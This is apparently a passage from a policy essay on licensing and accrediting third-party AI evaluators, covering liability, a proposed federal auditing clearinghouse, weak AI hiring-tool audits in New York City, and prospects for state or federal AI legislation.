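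Under this plan, an evaluator's approval could be very valuable, because a developer might not be able to release a model without it. But approval would not protect the developer from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability. The plan would therefore avoid the legal shield in Ohio's bill, but it would still need a transition rule for developers whose evaluator lost its license. The proposed speed limits could help, since a developer waiting for a new evaluator would fall behind less if its competitors also had to slow down.

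The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them directly and assign them to audits. An opt-in fee on industry would help finance new auditors. That funding could do more than accreditation to make the threat of removal credible, because the new auditors could replace one that was removed. If the clearinghouse assigned every audit, it could also keep any one auditor from gaining most of the market.

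The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. An auditor barred from performing these audits would lose little, because few employers need them.

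Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. If he is right, California or New York may have to decide whether to remove an AI overseer before any federal agency does.
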